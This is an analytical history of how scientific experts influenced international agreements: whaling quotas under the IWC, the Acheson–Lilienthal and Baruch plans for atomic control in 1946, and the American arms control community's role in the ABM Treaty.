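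Experts themselves may be divided along national lines. Dunlop cites Harrison's study of dioxins from pulp mills, in which experts contributed to differences between countries' policies, much as they did in the dispute over livestock hormones. In such cases, it is hard to tell whether experts interpreted the evidence differently and led their governments to adopt different policies, or governments already wanted different rules and promoted the experts who agreed with them. The IWC made it easy for governments to promote such experts, because each member could send as many representatives to the Scientific Committee as it liked.

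### Why evidence cannot settle a dispute about aims

Suppose, as a simplification, that a government supports a cut in whale catches only if *pB* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the cut will let the stock recover, *B* is the value the government places on recovery, and *C* is what it would lose from the cut. Research on whale populations mainly changes *p*, rather than *B* or *C*.

Suppose the cut would cost two governments 4 each, and one values recovery at 10 while the other values it at 3. If *p* is 0.3, the expected benefits are 3 and 0.9, so both governments oppose the cut. If new research raises *p* to 0.9, the expected benefits become 9 and 2.7. The governments now disagree, because the first supports the cut while the second still opposes it and would do so even if recovery were certain.

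Research can change *B* and *C* as well. A study might show that a larger whale stock would support a country's own fleet in ten years, or that a cheap substitute for whale oil exists. Haas's redefinition of interests works largely this way. But a government cannot learn from a survey of whales how to weigh future catches against this year's wages, or whether people should kill whales at all.

Governments that would all gain from a cut in pollution still have to decide who makes it. Adler and Haas cite a distinction drawn by Oran Young, a scholar of international regimes. While states are still discovering a problem, they can engage in integrative bargaining, which looks for joint gains. Once they negotiate over the consequences for each country, the bargaining becomes zero-sum. Anthony Zito's study of acid rain policy in the European Union fits this distinction because, as Cross summarises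 it, epistemic communities were more likely to have influence early in policymaking.

Divided policymakers also have a reason to choose experts who suit them. A minister who admits that a policy protects one industry invites opposition from everyone else, so it is safer to cite a scientist and move the argument to a subject that most voters, and many colleagues, cannot judge. If an estimate is uncertain enough, each government can find a competent scientist who sincerely interprets it in the way that suits its policy. Outsiders then see a scientific dispute that governments helped create by choosing who takes part.

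### Whaling quotas and scientific advice, 1946–1968

In 1946, the whaling countries and others signed a convention that created the IWC to conserve whale stocks and so make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry. The IWC could change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a government could exempt itself from a change by objecting within 90 days. The convention also barred the IWC from dividing the catch among countries.

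The Antarctic catch limit was set in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, traces the unit to agreements among whaling companies in the 1930s, which based it on each species' oil yield. Because the limit combined all four species, it gave no separate protection to the species that most needed it.

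Scientists supplied the original limit of 16,000 units, but they had little basis for it. One of the three who arrived at the figure recalled that the others preferred it to 15,000 or 20,000 because “it looked more reliable”. The New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1951) reported in July that the chairman, Professor B. Bergersen, considered the quota “on the high side”. Most members of the Scientific Committee came to agree during the 1950s, but they struggled to say how large a cut was necessary. The whaling states wanted high quotas, and the scientists had no alternative figure to offer.

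In 1961 the International Whaling Commission appointed three specialists in population dynamics from countries that did not send factory ships to the Antarctic. This Committee of Three, which later gained a fourth member, gave the specific advice that the larger committee had not managed to produce. For several years, governments still set catch limits higher than the evidence supported.

| Antarctic season | What scientists advised | Limit, in blue whale units |
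|---|---|---|
| 1946–47 | 16,000, as a rough estimate | 16,000 |
| 1950s | A lower limit, without an agreed figure | 16,000, later 15,000 |
| 1960–61 and 1961–62 | New committee began work in 1961 | None |
| 1963–64 | A larger cut than governments made | 10,000 |
| 1964–65 | A drastic further cut | None from the IWC; whaling states chose 8,000 |
| 1965–66 | Catches that the stocks could sustain | 4,500, with further cuts to follow |
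| 1967–68 | Catches that the stocks could sustain | 3,200 |

In 1964 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set no catch limit, because the whaling countries refused to cut as far as the evidence indicated and other members would not vote for a limit well above that level. *International Whaling Statistics No. LVI* (1965) records that Norway, Japan, the Soviet Union and the Netherlands then settled on 8,000 units among themselves. In May 1965 the IWC agreed on 4,500 units, which a British minister, quoted in Hansard (1965), welcomed as evidence of its determination to conserve the stocks. The IWC did not agree on a limit below the scientists' estimate of the sustainable yield until 1967, 21 years after the convention.

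The minister's explanation gives the scientists too much credit. By the mid-1960s the fleets could no longer find enough whales to fill even their reduced quotas. Most of the Antarctic whaling countries had stopped making a profit, and Japan and the Soviet Union bought out the others. Andresen thinks the more precise advice probably helped to bring quotas down, but that the shortage of whales mattered at least as much.

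The order of events also suggests that governments had to agree on how to divide the catch before they could act on the advice. Norway and the Netherlands left the IWC in 1959 because the whaling countries could not agree on national shares. The five countries concerned agreed on shares in 1962, outside the commission, and the large cuts began the following year. Fixed shares removed each fleet's reason to race the others for the catch. But the stocks were collapsing in the same years, so the agreement's effect is hard to isolate.

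### The 1982 moratorium

According to Peterson (1992), *Whalers, Cetologists, Environmentalists, and the International Management of Whaling*, cetologists shaped particular policies only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Whaling industry managers had more influence before then, and environmentalists had more afterwards.

The scientists' influence was greatest in 1974, when the IWC adopted a procedure based on the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that whalers could take indefinitely without depleting a stock further. The IWC was responding partly to a 1972 United Nations conference in Stockholm, which had called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The procedure banned commercial hunting of any stock more than 10 per cent below the level that would give the maximum sustainable yield. Whalers could take up to 90 per cent of that yield from healthier stocks.

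The procedure needed better data than the scientists had. Their estimates changed from year to year, and the catch limits changed with them. By the early 1980s, Gambell writes, the Scientific Committee could hardly agree on recommendations for any stock still open to commercial whaling. In 1982 the IWC set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986, which went well beyond anything the committee had agreed to recommend.

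Scientists' positions largely matched those of their governments. Scientists from non-whaling countries generally supported the moratorium and argued that whales should have the benefit of any doubt, while those from the main whaling countries saw no scientific case for a halt that covered every stock. The FAO told the IWC that there seemed to be no scientific justification for a global moratorium, and that an aesthetic or moral justification lay outside the commission's terms of reference. Sidney Holt, a member of the Committee of Three, disagreed and argued that a moratorium would allow “real science”, because researchers could study whales' social relations only if whaling stopped. Andresen concluded that the decision was mainly political, but acknowledged that he might be biased because he came from Norway, which opposed the moratorium.

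Because the experts were divided, the 1982 vote is weak evidence that governments overrode a scientific consensus. Events in the early 1990s are better evidence. The moratorium required a review by 1990 in light of the best scientific advice. In 1991 the Scientific Committee, with a minority dissenting, recommended a cautious new method of calculating catch limits that would have allowed no catch from a stock below half its original size. The IWC adopted the method but raised the threshold to 54 per cent. According to Andresen, scientists no longer doubted that some species were abundant enough to hunt, yet most member governments still opposed any commercial catch. The abstract of *Science and Policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes a "battle over values" in which governments paid little attention to the more sophisticated scientific advice.

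Member governments overrode the scientists in the 1950s and early 1960s, when they allowed more whaling than the scientists thought safe, and again in the early 1990s, when they allowed less than most of the committee would have accepted.

American pressure did more than scientific argument to make the whaling moratorium effective. The United States could halve a country's fishing allocation in American waters and restrict imports of its fish. In 1984 it promised not to use these measures against Japan for three years, and Japan agreed to withdraw its objection to the moratorium. Japan ended its commercial whaling by 1988.

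### The Anglo-American settlement of the 1940s

Whaling might be an unfair test of expert influence, since people disagree strongly about whether to kill whales at all. G. John Ikenberry's contribution to the 1992 special issue covered a more conventional subject, the economic order that Britain and the United States planned during the Second World War. Their negotiations led to the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

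Haas calls this a limiting case and says expert agreement was possible only in areas “removed from the political whirl”. Cross summarises the same study more favourably, saying that an influential group of economists and officials who followed John Maynard Keynes persuaded both governments of its policy goals.

Ikenberry's own argument in *A World Economy Restored* is closer to Cross's summary than to Haas's. He accepted that the two governments began with very different positions and that each was divided internally. He also thought power and material interests were compatible with several economic orders. In his view, the economists helped governments define their interests, shaped the agenda and built coalitions for a settlement. They did this partly by moving the talks from trade, where the two governments were deadlocked, to money, where Keynesian ideas offered a middle ground.

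If Ikenberry is right, the experts steered the negotiations towards a subject on which agreement was possible, rather than simply happening to agree on one that politicians had left alone. Haas's caution still applies to trade, the subject they steered away from. Trade remained contentious, and the planned International Trade Organization never came into being because the US Congress did not approve its charter.

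American power also affected the monetary agreement. John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury were both economists with broadly similar aims, but they differed on how much creditors should contribute. Keynes wanted a generous system of credit that would put pressure on countries with trade surpluses as well as on those with deficits. The United States expected to be the main lender, and the final agreement was closer to White's more limited plan. Both men were also negotiating on behalf of their governments, which makes it difficult to separate their influence as experts from that of the governments they represented.

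### Experts as one party to a bargain

Sebenius's point about winning coalitions fits these cases, since the experts were only one group among several in each negotiation. Dunlop infers that shared knowledge may have its full effect only with the help of more politically astute groups. If so, the experts' influence depends on the wider bargain as well as the quality of their advice.

Allies can also take over the experts' cause. Some whale scientists worked closely with environmental groups that opposed all whaling. Any state could join the IWC, whether or not it hunted whales, and many new members joined from the late 1970s. Once opponents of whaling had the three-quarters majority they needed, they no longer needed the scientists who favoured limited catches. Dunlop points out that scholars have yet to explain what happens to an expert community and its beliefs as such alliances become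 established.

Sebenius explains which side wins better than he explains why each side wants what it does. The economists of the 1940s built coalitions, as he would expect, but according to Ikenberry they also changed how the governments saw their own interests.

In a 2004 article, *When Does Power Listen to Truth?*, Haas argued that governments are more likely to listen to experts when their knowledge is usable, meaning it is accurate and politicians can act on it. He also thought scientists have more influence when they reach a consensus somewhat independently of governments before presenting it to them.

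The whaling case supports part of this argument. The Committee of Three was more independent than the full Scientific Committee and gave clearer advice. Andresen believes this improvement in expertise strengthened the IWC's authority. In the 1980s, when scientists' views largely followed their countries' positions, the Scientific Committee could not agree on advice about commercial catches. Despite the Committee of Three's independence, however, governments resisted its findings for several years and complied only when whaling had become much less profitable.

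### Do experts still decide the form of an agreement?

In response to critics who pointed to the role of power, Haas suggested that expert networks influence the form of policy choices, while the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the experts' preferences. Scientists might therefore be unable to make governments agree, but still influence what an agreement looks like.

Peterson's study offers some support. She argues that the cetologists always had enough influence to limit the options, even when other groups were stronger. In her view, they prevented the measures most favourable to whalers in the 1940s and 1950s, and later the most preservationist ones. The moratorium's wording fits this claim, because it set catch limits at zero subject to a scientific review rather than declaring a permanent ban. The 1974 procedure is a clearer example, since its categories and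 safety margins came from population biology.

The evidence from the early years is much weaker. Andresen doubts that the quotas improved matters, and suggests that by the early 1960s the whales might have been no worse off without any regulation. If so, the extreme options that the scientists kept out of consideration would have made little practical difference. The later evidence is mixed too. The moratorium was formally provisional, but most governments still refused to allow commercial whaling after the review produced a method for setting quotas.

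The blue whale unit is the most awkward case for Haas. The companies' method of counting whales remained in use until 1972, even though how to count them seems like a technical question. Separate quotas for each species would have protected scarce whales better, but would also have restricted which whales a fleet could hunt. Similarly, the size of the new fund at Bretton Woods was both a design question and a question of how much the United States would lend. Experts seem to have most control over the form of an agreement when that form has little effect on who pays. When a unit of measurement or a lending limit shifts large costs from one country to another, governments have good reason to decide it themselves.

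## The scientists' plan for international control of atomic energy, 1944–1946

In early 1946, five consultants to the US State Department designed an international body to own the world's uranium. They left the government to decide the timetable for setting it up, although the timetable of a disarmament treaty determines which country takes the larger risk. President Harry Truman then gave the proposal to a financier, Bernard Baruch, who changed several of its terms. The Soviet Union would not accept the revised plan, and both it and the United States continued their bomb programmes.

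### Early proposals, 1944–1945

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr began pressing for international control while the bomb was still a secret. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, and to open negotiations. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he had mostly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr had come “very near the edge of mortal crimes” by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

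In a memorandum for Roosevelt, Bohr called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain who would check that countries complied, or what would become of existing plants and uranium.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office, and his colleague James Conant warned the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They wanted to share the science with every country, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections.

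After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the subject became public and urgent. In November, Bush gave the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, a fuller plan. Countries would begin by exchanging scientific information, then open their plants and raw materials to United Nations inspectors while sharing more practical knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Byrnes had been more hawkish, but had found that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. He took a version of the plan to Moscow in December, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). The General Assembly authorised it in January 1946.

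### Why the consultants rejected inspection

Byrnes still needed a detailed proposal for the new commission. He appointed a committee led by Dean Acheson, his under secretary. Its members included Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The committee wanted consultants who could study the problem full time. Groves pushed for his own technical advisers, but the committee chose a board led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that produced electricity. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from a telephone company, the chemical company Monsanto and General Electric.

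Oppenheimer taught his colleagues on the board the physics and then led the drafting of their plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the others knew little or nothing about atomic energy. This is slightly unfair to Charles Thomas of Monsanto, whom an earlier panel of scientists had consulted about its peaceful uses, but of the board's members, only Oppenheimer could have supplied the central ideas.

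The board worked for more than seven weeks and visited Los Alamos and the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain that they began, like most people, by looking for a way to make inspection work. They concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security if governments kept their own atomic industries.

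One difficulty was that peaceful and military work involved many of the same steps. A reactor that produces heat can also produce plutonium, a bomb material. An inspector who found such a reactor would have to establish what its owners intended to do with the plutonium, which is hard to do by inspection. Every stage from the mine to the weapon needed some control because checks at any single stage would not be reliable enough on their own.

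Inspection would also have taken an enormous number of people. The board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, a factory that separates the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary kind. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The board doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting, and would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them.

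The board thought national rivalry was a deeper problem than any of these. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme itself. More inspectors might add to the suspicion, since inspecting a country meant constantly questioning its good faith.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The board proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The board considered an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into uranium-235 or plutonium, or making the weapon.

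The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and would run the mines and refineries. This seemed feasible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and geologists believed that it occurred in high concentrations only under special conditions. Thorium can't sustain a reaction alone, but with enough uranium it can be turned into a bomb material, so the board included it.

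The Authority would also own and operate the large production plants, such as Oak Ridge and the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. It alone would conduct research on atomic explosives, because the board thought an agency ignorant of new weapons could not tell which activities had become dangerous.

Governments, universities and companies could do everything else. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually build power stations, but they would depend on fuel leased from the Authority. The board calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about a kilowatt from the dangerous plants that made its fuel, so the Authority would generate roughly half of all atomic power.

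International ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal, and inspectors would not have to follow ore from national mines to check that it was used for peaceful purposes. Some inspection would still be needed, but engineers who visited power stations to give advice could do much of it. If the Authority had no right to enter a suspicious site, the board suggested asking a body such as the International Court to request access.

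The board also wanted to prevent any country from gaining a decisive lead if the Authority collapsed or a government seized the plants on its territory. The Authority would therefore distribute its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. Each country would have some facilities within reach, and knowing that others did too might discourage any of them from breaking the agreement.

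This insurance would have been weak at first, because the big plants in 1946 were in the United States and the balance would have existed only once the Authority had built others elsewhere. The United States would have had to help the Soviet Union, its main rival, acquire plants that the Soviets might later seize, and the Soviets would have had to wait for them.

### The mistake about denaturing

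The board needed a fuel that governments could use in power stations but not in bombs. Oppenheimer proposed denaturing uranium-235 or plutonium by adding another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. A reactor could still use the mixture, but the board believed that no known method would make an effective explosive from it. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so a country would need a complex plant and skilled engineers to remove the added one.

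Much of the plan depended on denaturing. The board estimated that a government which seized the fuel of one power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, which would give other countries time to respond. Without effective denaturing, the Authority would have been leasing out potential bomb material, and the line between safe and dangerous reactors would have had to move.

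Other scientists criticised denaturing as impractical soon after the State Department published the report in March 1946. So did Groves, although he had signed the committee's letter recommending the report. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative fix that later experience has not supported, and they think its weakness was plausibly foreseeable at the time.

Barnard and colleagues warned that a country could remove the denaturant, that future discoveries might make denatured material usable in weapons, and that the Authority would have to keep reconsidering what was safe. But they still used denaturing to decide which reactors governments could own. They also withheld some facts for security reasons, so outside scientists who wanted to check their conclusions had less information than the board.

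The mistake was in the part of the plan where the politicians most needed expert advice. Lilienthal could judge for himself whether inspectors would be unpopular, but he had to rely on Oppenheimer and other scientists about isotopes. But the error does not explain why the negotiations failed, because Soviet and American objections centred on who would give up what, and when.

### Baruch's changes

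Truman appointed Baruch as the American representative on the UNAEC in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch demanded the power to shape policy, saying he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. His advisers were friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy. In June he presented a revised plan, and a few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival one.

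| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Owned or leased by the Authority | Left to private industry, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Early steps | Begin with raw materials, timetable left open | Begin with a survey of Soviet resources | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up late, at an unspecified date | Given up late | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
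| Violations | Early warning, so that other countries can act | Swift and certain punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Penalties set by each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | No proposal to remove it | Removed for atomic matters | Kept |

The survey gave the Soviet Union the strongest reason to refuse. American war planners knew so little about the country that they had great difficulty choosing targets there, and a list of uranium deposits and atomic plants would have helped them. The United States could have stopped cooperating once it had the information, having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made this objection inside the government. He said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both at once.

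The threat of punishment made this worse. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so the Soviet government had to consider that a dispute about compliance might end in an American atomic attack. That was a reason not to sign the treaty if it planned to cheat, and even if it planned to obey, it had to fear a false accusation.

Removing the veto would have let a Security Council dominated by the United States and its allies legally order punishment for breaking the treaty. Baruch treated this as central to his plan, but Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway and other countries could go to war without a vote. Baruch had told Americans so often that removing the veto was vital that he could not easily drop the demand. His insistence antagonised the Soviet Union,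 though removing the veto would have added little to American security.

Private mining probably mattered least to Soviet leaders, but it weakened the board's design. Once companies could legally mine uranium, a mine was no longer a violation in itself, and inspectors again had to find out where the ore was going. The change protected American companies, but it did nothing for the Soviet Union, which had no private industry, and gave it less assurance that Western ore would stay out of bombs.

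The imbalance between the two countries predated Baruch. The board had also expected the Authority to begin with raw materials, which would have required access for foreign geologists, and to take over explosives last. Acheson's committee pointed out that the board's plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. When the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* attacked the Baruch Plan, it asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the process, an objection that also applied to the board's plan.

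The Gromyko Plan reversed the risk, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think Soviet leaders did not expect Washington to agree and proposed the plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

In December 1946, ten countries on the UNAEC voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions effectively blocked the plan, which could not work without the Soviet Union.

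### Groves and the use of secrecy

Experts inside the government disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last, and secrecy prevented a proper debate. Bush and Conant had warned that a rival could catch up within four years, but from November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, a little under five years after Bush and Conant's warning.

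Groves was confident largely because he believed that the United States and its allies could control nearly all of the high-grade uranium ore and that the Soviet Union could not use poorer deposits. Few people could question this assumption, because the effort to buy up the ore was secret. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought that the Soviet Union could obtain good ore, but the rules against sharing information between parts of the Manhattan Project made it harder for them to argue this. Truman accepted Groves's view. Groves's predictions also carried more weight with the public than anyone else's, because people expected him to have the most secret information. Even so, in surveys in September 1945, 90 per cent of Americans thought that other countries would soon build the bomb.

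Secrecy misled the military too. In January 1946 its planners planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. The United States had about seven at the end of that year. Truman did not know how few there were until 1947. Officials who believed they had a large arsenal and a long monopoly had little reason to fear an arms race or to make concessions to avoid one.

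Groves was inconsistent about secrecy. He supported the August 1945 publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States had built the bomb, partly because he wanted to justify the project's cost. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Szilard and Lilienthal, who generally wanted more openness, then criticised Groves for giving too much away, hoping to discredit military control of atomic energy.

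In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring made international control less popular with the public and officials. Groves may have leaked the story, although historians also suspect J. Edgar Hoover's FBI. Scientists grew more cautious when they heard that a congressional committee might investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge for disloyalty.

The scientists had poor access to Truman throughout. After first meeting Oppenheimer privately in October 1945, Truman called him a “cry-baby scientist” and kept him at a distance. As a result, Oppenheimer had no say in who would present the American plan, although he wrote most of it. Baruch's appointment surprised the scientists, and they found no effective way to respond.

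### Were the atomic scientists an epistemic community?

In 1945 and early 1946, the scientists who campaigned for international control came close to Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They had unquestioned expertise and agreed about the physics. Most believed that there was no single “atomic secret” to protect, that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years, and that an arms race would follow. They thought scientists had a duty to prevent atomic war. In June 1945 a group led by James Franck at the University of Chicago told Stimson that any agreement to prevent nuclear armament needed “actual and efficient controls”.

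By the end of the decade, the scientists no longer shared a common aim. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises a 1962 book in which Robert Gilpin described how they divided. Some kept arguing for international control. Others, including Oppenheimer, came to accept that the United States needed atomic bombs to contain the Soviet Union, but wanted to limit their number and power. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence thought an arms race was unavoidable until the two countries had settled their political differences. The disagreement became open in 1949 and 1950, when the government was deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb.

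These scientists still agreed about most of the physics but were divided over Soviet intentions and how much danger the United States should accept, questions on which their training gave them no special authority. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the negotiations because he no longer believed that the Soviet Union could be a partner. This counts in his favour on Haas's test, since he changed his advice when events contradicted it. It also shows that the scientists' policy had depended on a political judgement from the start.

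The consultants' board was a different kind of group, with only a minority of scientists. Barnard and colleagues described themselves as five men who had begun far apart and ended in complete agreement. Their agreement is a good example of shared knowledge changing what people want. But it also illustrates the problem with Cross's idea of cohesion, because the members' agreement about denaturing reflected their trust in Oppenheimer as much as any independent knowledge.

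A limitation that mattered more for the result was that almost none of the community's members could influence the Soviet government. The ozone scientists, by contrast, later worked on both sides of the Atlantic, so European governments could hear the same account from their own experts. Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy personally and gave his diplomats little freedom. D. V. Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any international controlling body would probably be American in practice. When Szilard published an open letter to Stalin, the US Justice Department considered prosecuting him for negotiating with a foreign government.

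Within the United States, the scientists had a large influence on the form of the proposal but very little on the terms that determined who took the risks. In Adler and Haas's framework, they were successful innovators whose idea spread widely at home but failed at the selection stage.

### Could better politics have saved the plan?

Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to learn how politics works and to find allies early. Supporters of international control missed some opportunities. Byrnes excluded influential members of Congress from his diplomacy in late 1945, and they undermined it. During 1946, American scientists put more effort into campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy at home than into analysing the international plan. They disagreed about domestic control too, with Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supporting a bill that most younger scientists opposed because it gave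 the military too much power.

With better organisation, the scientists might have persuaded Truman to choose a different representative. The American proposal might then have kept the veto and asked both countries to disclose their resources at the same time. That would have tested Soviet intentions more fairly and made a refusal harder to defend.

The scientists' plan probably would not have produced an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each likely to be enough to make it fail. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, where the Soviet army was much larger than theirs. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed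 the Soviet Union to attack, and no board of consultants could have solved that problem by changing the plan's design.

Historians disagree about how much individual leaders mattered. Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt would probably have handled the matter differently from Truman, but Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko believe Truman was more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union at the start of his presidency than Roosevelt was at the end of his. Most of the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite see Baruch as a weak supporter of control who preferred no deal to a risky one, while Shane Maddock argues that Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda. If Maddock is right, the December vote is poor evidence of how the Soviet Union would have responded to a serious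 offer.

Lilienthal later blamed the idea itself. In lectures in 1963, which *Technological Internationalism and World Order* by Zaidi quotes at length, he said that he and his colleagues had followed a myth. Because the bomb was so powerful, they had felt obliged to look for one “Grand Solution” and had treated a set of military and diplomatic problems as a single problem about atoms. Zaidi replies that the proposals of the 1940s were more varied than Lilienthal remembered. Bush's early plan had begun with little more than an exchange of scientific information. Such a modest agreement might have been easier to reach, though it would have left both countries free to build bombs.

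The case can't settle whether such an agreement was possible. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is a single observation, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, and they advise readers to learn from how officials formed their beliefs rather than from the talks' failure. Their own verdict calls for the same caution, because historians know far more about Washington than about Moscow in these years, and some of the evidence about Stalin is retrospective. For example, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

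## Expert groups and technical agencies in later nuclear agreements

After the 1946 plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union did not return to the idea of international ownership of atomic energy. Over the next fifty years, they and other governments agreed on narrower measures: limits on missile defences, bans on nuclear tests, common standards for radiation doses and inspections of civil nuclear plants. Experts took part in all of these. Some could rely only on their arguments and a few contacts in government, while others had measuring instruments and a legal right to enter nuclear facilities.

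### The American arms control community

*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler 1992) argues that an American epistemic community developed the idea of arms control, that the US government then adopted it as the basis for talks with the Soviet Union, and that the result was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Disarmers want governments to get rid of weapons, while arms controllers accept that rivals will keep them and try to limit the kinds that tempt either side to shoot first.

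The community's members were physicists, economists and strategists at universities and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Nobody had appointed them as a group, but several had access to the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Dwight Eisenhower set up after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Their role was only advisory. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of a government study of nuclear defence, which convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major war.

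The experts objected to missile defence because it could encourage a first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 900 of them. The other 100 could still devastate the attacker's cities, so the attack would be suicidal. But if the attacker has defences that can stop 100 missiles, it might expect to survive. Those defences would be nearly useless against all 1,000, so they give the most help to whichever side strikes first. In a crisis, each government would then fear that the other was about to attack, and would have a reason to attack before it did.

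It followed that each country should leave its own cities open to attack and not aim at the other's missiles. Most senior American officers found this odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. But the idea spread quickly among civilians. A 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus* on arms control was expanded into a book, whose first printing of 20,000 copies sold out.

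The community had two main factions with different theories of war. One believed that wars come from conflicts of interest between nations, and that weapons mainly affect whether a crisis gets out of hand. The other believed that armaments themselves cause tension, and hoped that arms control would be a step towards disarmament. Almost everyone in both factions agreed on what governments should do in the next few years. Both factions opposed strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won.

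Haas's definition requires members to share causal beliefs. These experts did not agree on the cause of war, but they did agree on how missile defences would affect the balance between two nuclear powers, which was the causal belief necessary for the negotiations. Adler's case suggests that a community can function with much less agreement than the definition implies, as long as its members agree on the effects of the measure under discussion.

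*The Purposes of Arms Control (2018)* offers a different reading, in which the treaty succeeded because it served several purposes at once. Supporters could present it as a step towards disarmament, a way to keep the balance stable or a way to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. On this reading, the arms controllers supplied one of the arguments for the treaty, and people who rejected their theory could still vote for the treaty.

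### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The theory was of little use unless Soviet leaders accepted it too. American scientists explained it at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957. They also explained it at the Dartmouth conferences from 1959 and in a smaller study group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led for ten years from 1965. The Americans attended as private individuals, but Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's permission. When Pugwash's secretary, Joseph Rotblat, proposed a meeting on nuclear tests in January 1960, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the party's Central Committee whether he could send a delegation.

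The American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The paper had no immediate effect on Soviet policy. That November the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be an interceptor missile, and in June 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Lyndon Johnson that defences saved lives and that the real problem was offensive weapons. Yet within a few years Soviet negotiators wanted an agreement to limit missile defences, even without one on offensive missiles.

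The American government needed persuading as well. Wang (2019) recounts in *Controlled Exchanges* that Johnson's administration conceded that no missile defence it could build would stop a Soviet attack, but decided in 1967 to build a smaller one against China. Many scientists opposed it in public. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke out or advised the government on defence were against it.

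President Richard Nixon, who inherited the project, resented his advisers' opposition to it. He announced that scientists should stay out of politics, and in 1973 he abolished the Science Advisory Committee. But Doty and three other physicists and chemists who had served on it were already informally advising Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. A president could remove the experts' official positions at any time, and once Nixon did, their influence depended on Doty's friendship with Kissinger.

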